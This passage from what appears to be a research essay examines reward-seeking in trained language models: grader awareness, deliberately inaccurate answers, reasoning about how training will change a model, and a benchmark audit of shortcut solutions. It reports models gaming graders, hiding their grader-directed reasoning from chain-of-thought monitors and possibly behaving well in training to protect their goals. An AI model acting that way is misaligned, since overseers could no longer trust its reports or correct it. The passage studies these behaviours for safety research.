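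At other times the model wrote such plans in its chain of thought. After accidentally getting the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, an earlier version wrote that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Reading the chain of thought therefore catches some of this behaviour, but we can't estimate from it how much is missed.

Højmark and colleagues cite measurements from two later Anthropic models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from the activations, and found that the model distinguished easily exploited environments from others, and did so more as training went on.

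Anthropic also pushed Fable 5's activations away from its representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is much better evidence that the model was using what it knew about the grader than a probe alone, which can only detect that the information is present. A model could use that knowledge simply to work out what a vague task requires, so awareness of a grader doesn't imply a plan to deceive it.

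The accidental exposure of Mythos Preview's reasoning during training might have encouraged the model to leave such thoughts out, but these measurements don't show whether it had that effect.

### Reasoning about future training

A model that knows it is in training can also consider how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* and call it update-aware reasoning. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, for example, that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It did this without being prompted to, in tasks that didn't mention training.

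On December 8, 2026, OpenAI reported the same behaviour in an internal research model during reinforcement learning. It appeared in about 40 of 500,000 sampled rollouts, or one in 12,500, according to Techkoll's *Open AI såg intern modell resonera om hur den påverkar framtida modeller* (2026), a Swedish news report. OpenAI's examples include the model:

- avoiding behaviour that training could reinforce;
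- adding warnings or disclosures with training in mind;
- asking for an output to be excluded from training, or for a rollout to get a negative reward.

Asking for a negative reward is the opposite of reward-seeking, at least in the short term, but Højmark and Newman guess that this reasoning in GLM-5.3 grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. The goals GLM-5.3 was protecting seemed to be ones its developer would approve of. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training so that training doesn't change those goals.

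Developers can study how models work towards the grader only while the models still write about it in their chain of thought. Such passages appear in one rollout in 12,500, about a twelfth as often as the mentions of misaligned goals in Redwood's scenario about OpenAI's accident, so a reward on the reasoning could suppress them with even less chance of anyone noticing.

### Right answers by the wrong method

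A model can reach a right answer by a bad method even when it isn't aiming at the score, as in rollout B of the mask problem. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited how often this happens on science benchmarks. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it replaced the step the problem was meant to test with, for example, a guess or a numerical search that didn't establish the answer. Unusual but valid methods didn't count as shortcuts.

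The researchers collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition and frontier problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions from three of the models, and the researchers used these labels to refine a panel of three language-model judges. The judges received the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and no model judged its own solutions.

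| Model | Accuracy | Right answers flagged as shortcuts | Accuracy without flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
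| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy but falls to third place when flagged answers don't count. The comparison slightly favours Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, which were also the judges. A solution was flagged if two of the three judges agreed, but a judge didn't vote on its own solutions, so both of the others had to agree to flag them.

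Ren and colleagues call all these rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the sound solutions. The rates are better read as rough estimates. The panel did undercount on the labelled set, where 35% of solutions were shortcuts, but with the same error rates it would overcount whenever the true share was below about 30%, as it may well be for the strongest models. The error rates must also vary, since the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, far fewer than if it had wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones.

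The paper's definition of a shortcut is also debatable. In one of its main examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. The paper calls this a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer is correct. The model also described its method openly, so a reasoning reward based on this definition would penalise a valid method and an honest account of it.

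Shortcuts became more common as problems got harder, from 2.2% of solutions on easy problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The form of the answer also seems to matter. PHYBench, a hard physics test, had one of the lowest rates, at 16%, perhaps because its answers are formulas, which are harder to guess and check than whole numbers.

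On the harder problems, a prompt that discouraged shortcuts and let the models decline to answer reduced shortcuts from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but accuracy without flagged answers fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost answers became refusals, so the models usually had no sound solution to give instead. They had one more often on competition maths, where a version of the prompt raised accuracy without flagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%.

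The audit trained no models, so it can't test whether answer-only rewards cause these shortcuts. Some of its results fit that explanation poorly. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model, had the highest rate of shortcuts. Newer versions of GPT and Gemini took fewer shortcuts than older ones, though Claude Opus 4.8 took more than 4.7. Like students, models may guess mainly because a problem is too hard for them, and outcome rewards may merely fail to discourage the guessing.

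### What a reward on reasoning would change

The audit provides the best argument for rewarding reasoning, because even an imperfect reader can catch many shortcuts that an answer key misses. If a trainer rewarded right answers only when a panel with the error rates above accepted the solution, a sound solution would earn the reward 83% of the time and a shortcut 39% of the time. This advantage would last only until the policy learned which shortcuts the panel misses.

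Reward-seeking is the best argument against letting a model reward its own chain of thought, because a policy that models its grader could learn to exploit that reward much faster. In the simple theory of how traits spread, a flattering phrase has to appear by chance before training can reinforce it. But a late o3 checkpoint changed its coding style to suit a grader it had only read about, so a similar policy might start out writing whatever reasoning it believed the grader would reward. It might also leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning, so that a reward on that reasoning couldn't affect them.

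The promise-breaking test complicates this argument, since the same checkpoint became far more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A grader that reliably rewarded honest reasoning might therefore elicit it, even from a reward-seeker. But such a policy would have reason to stay honest only where it believed the grader could detect dishonesty, and a grader that reads only text often can't.

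None of these observations shows which part of training is responsible. The rise in o3's gap coincided with more reinforcement learning, but the model also became more capable and more aware of its situation. Models can also learn about graders from ordinary text or pick up the habit from earlier models' transcripts. Trait Selection Decomposition might help separate these pressures within a run. To isolate the effect of a reasoning reward, researchers would have to train the same starting model with and without one, then give both versions the contrasting documents.
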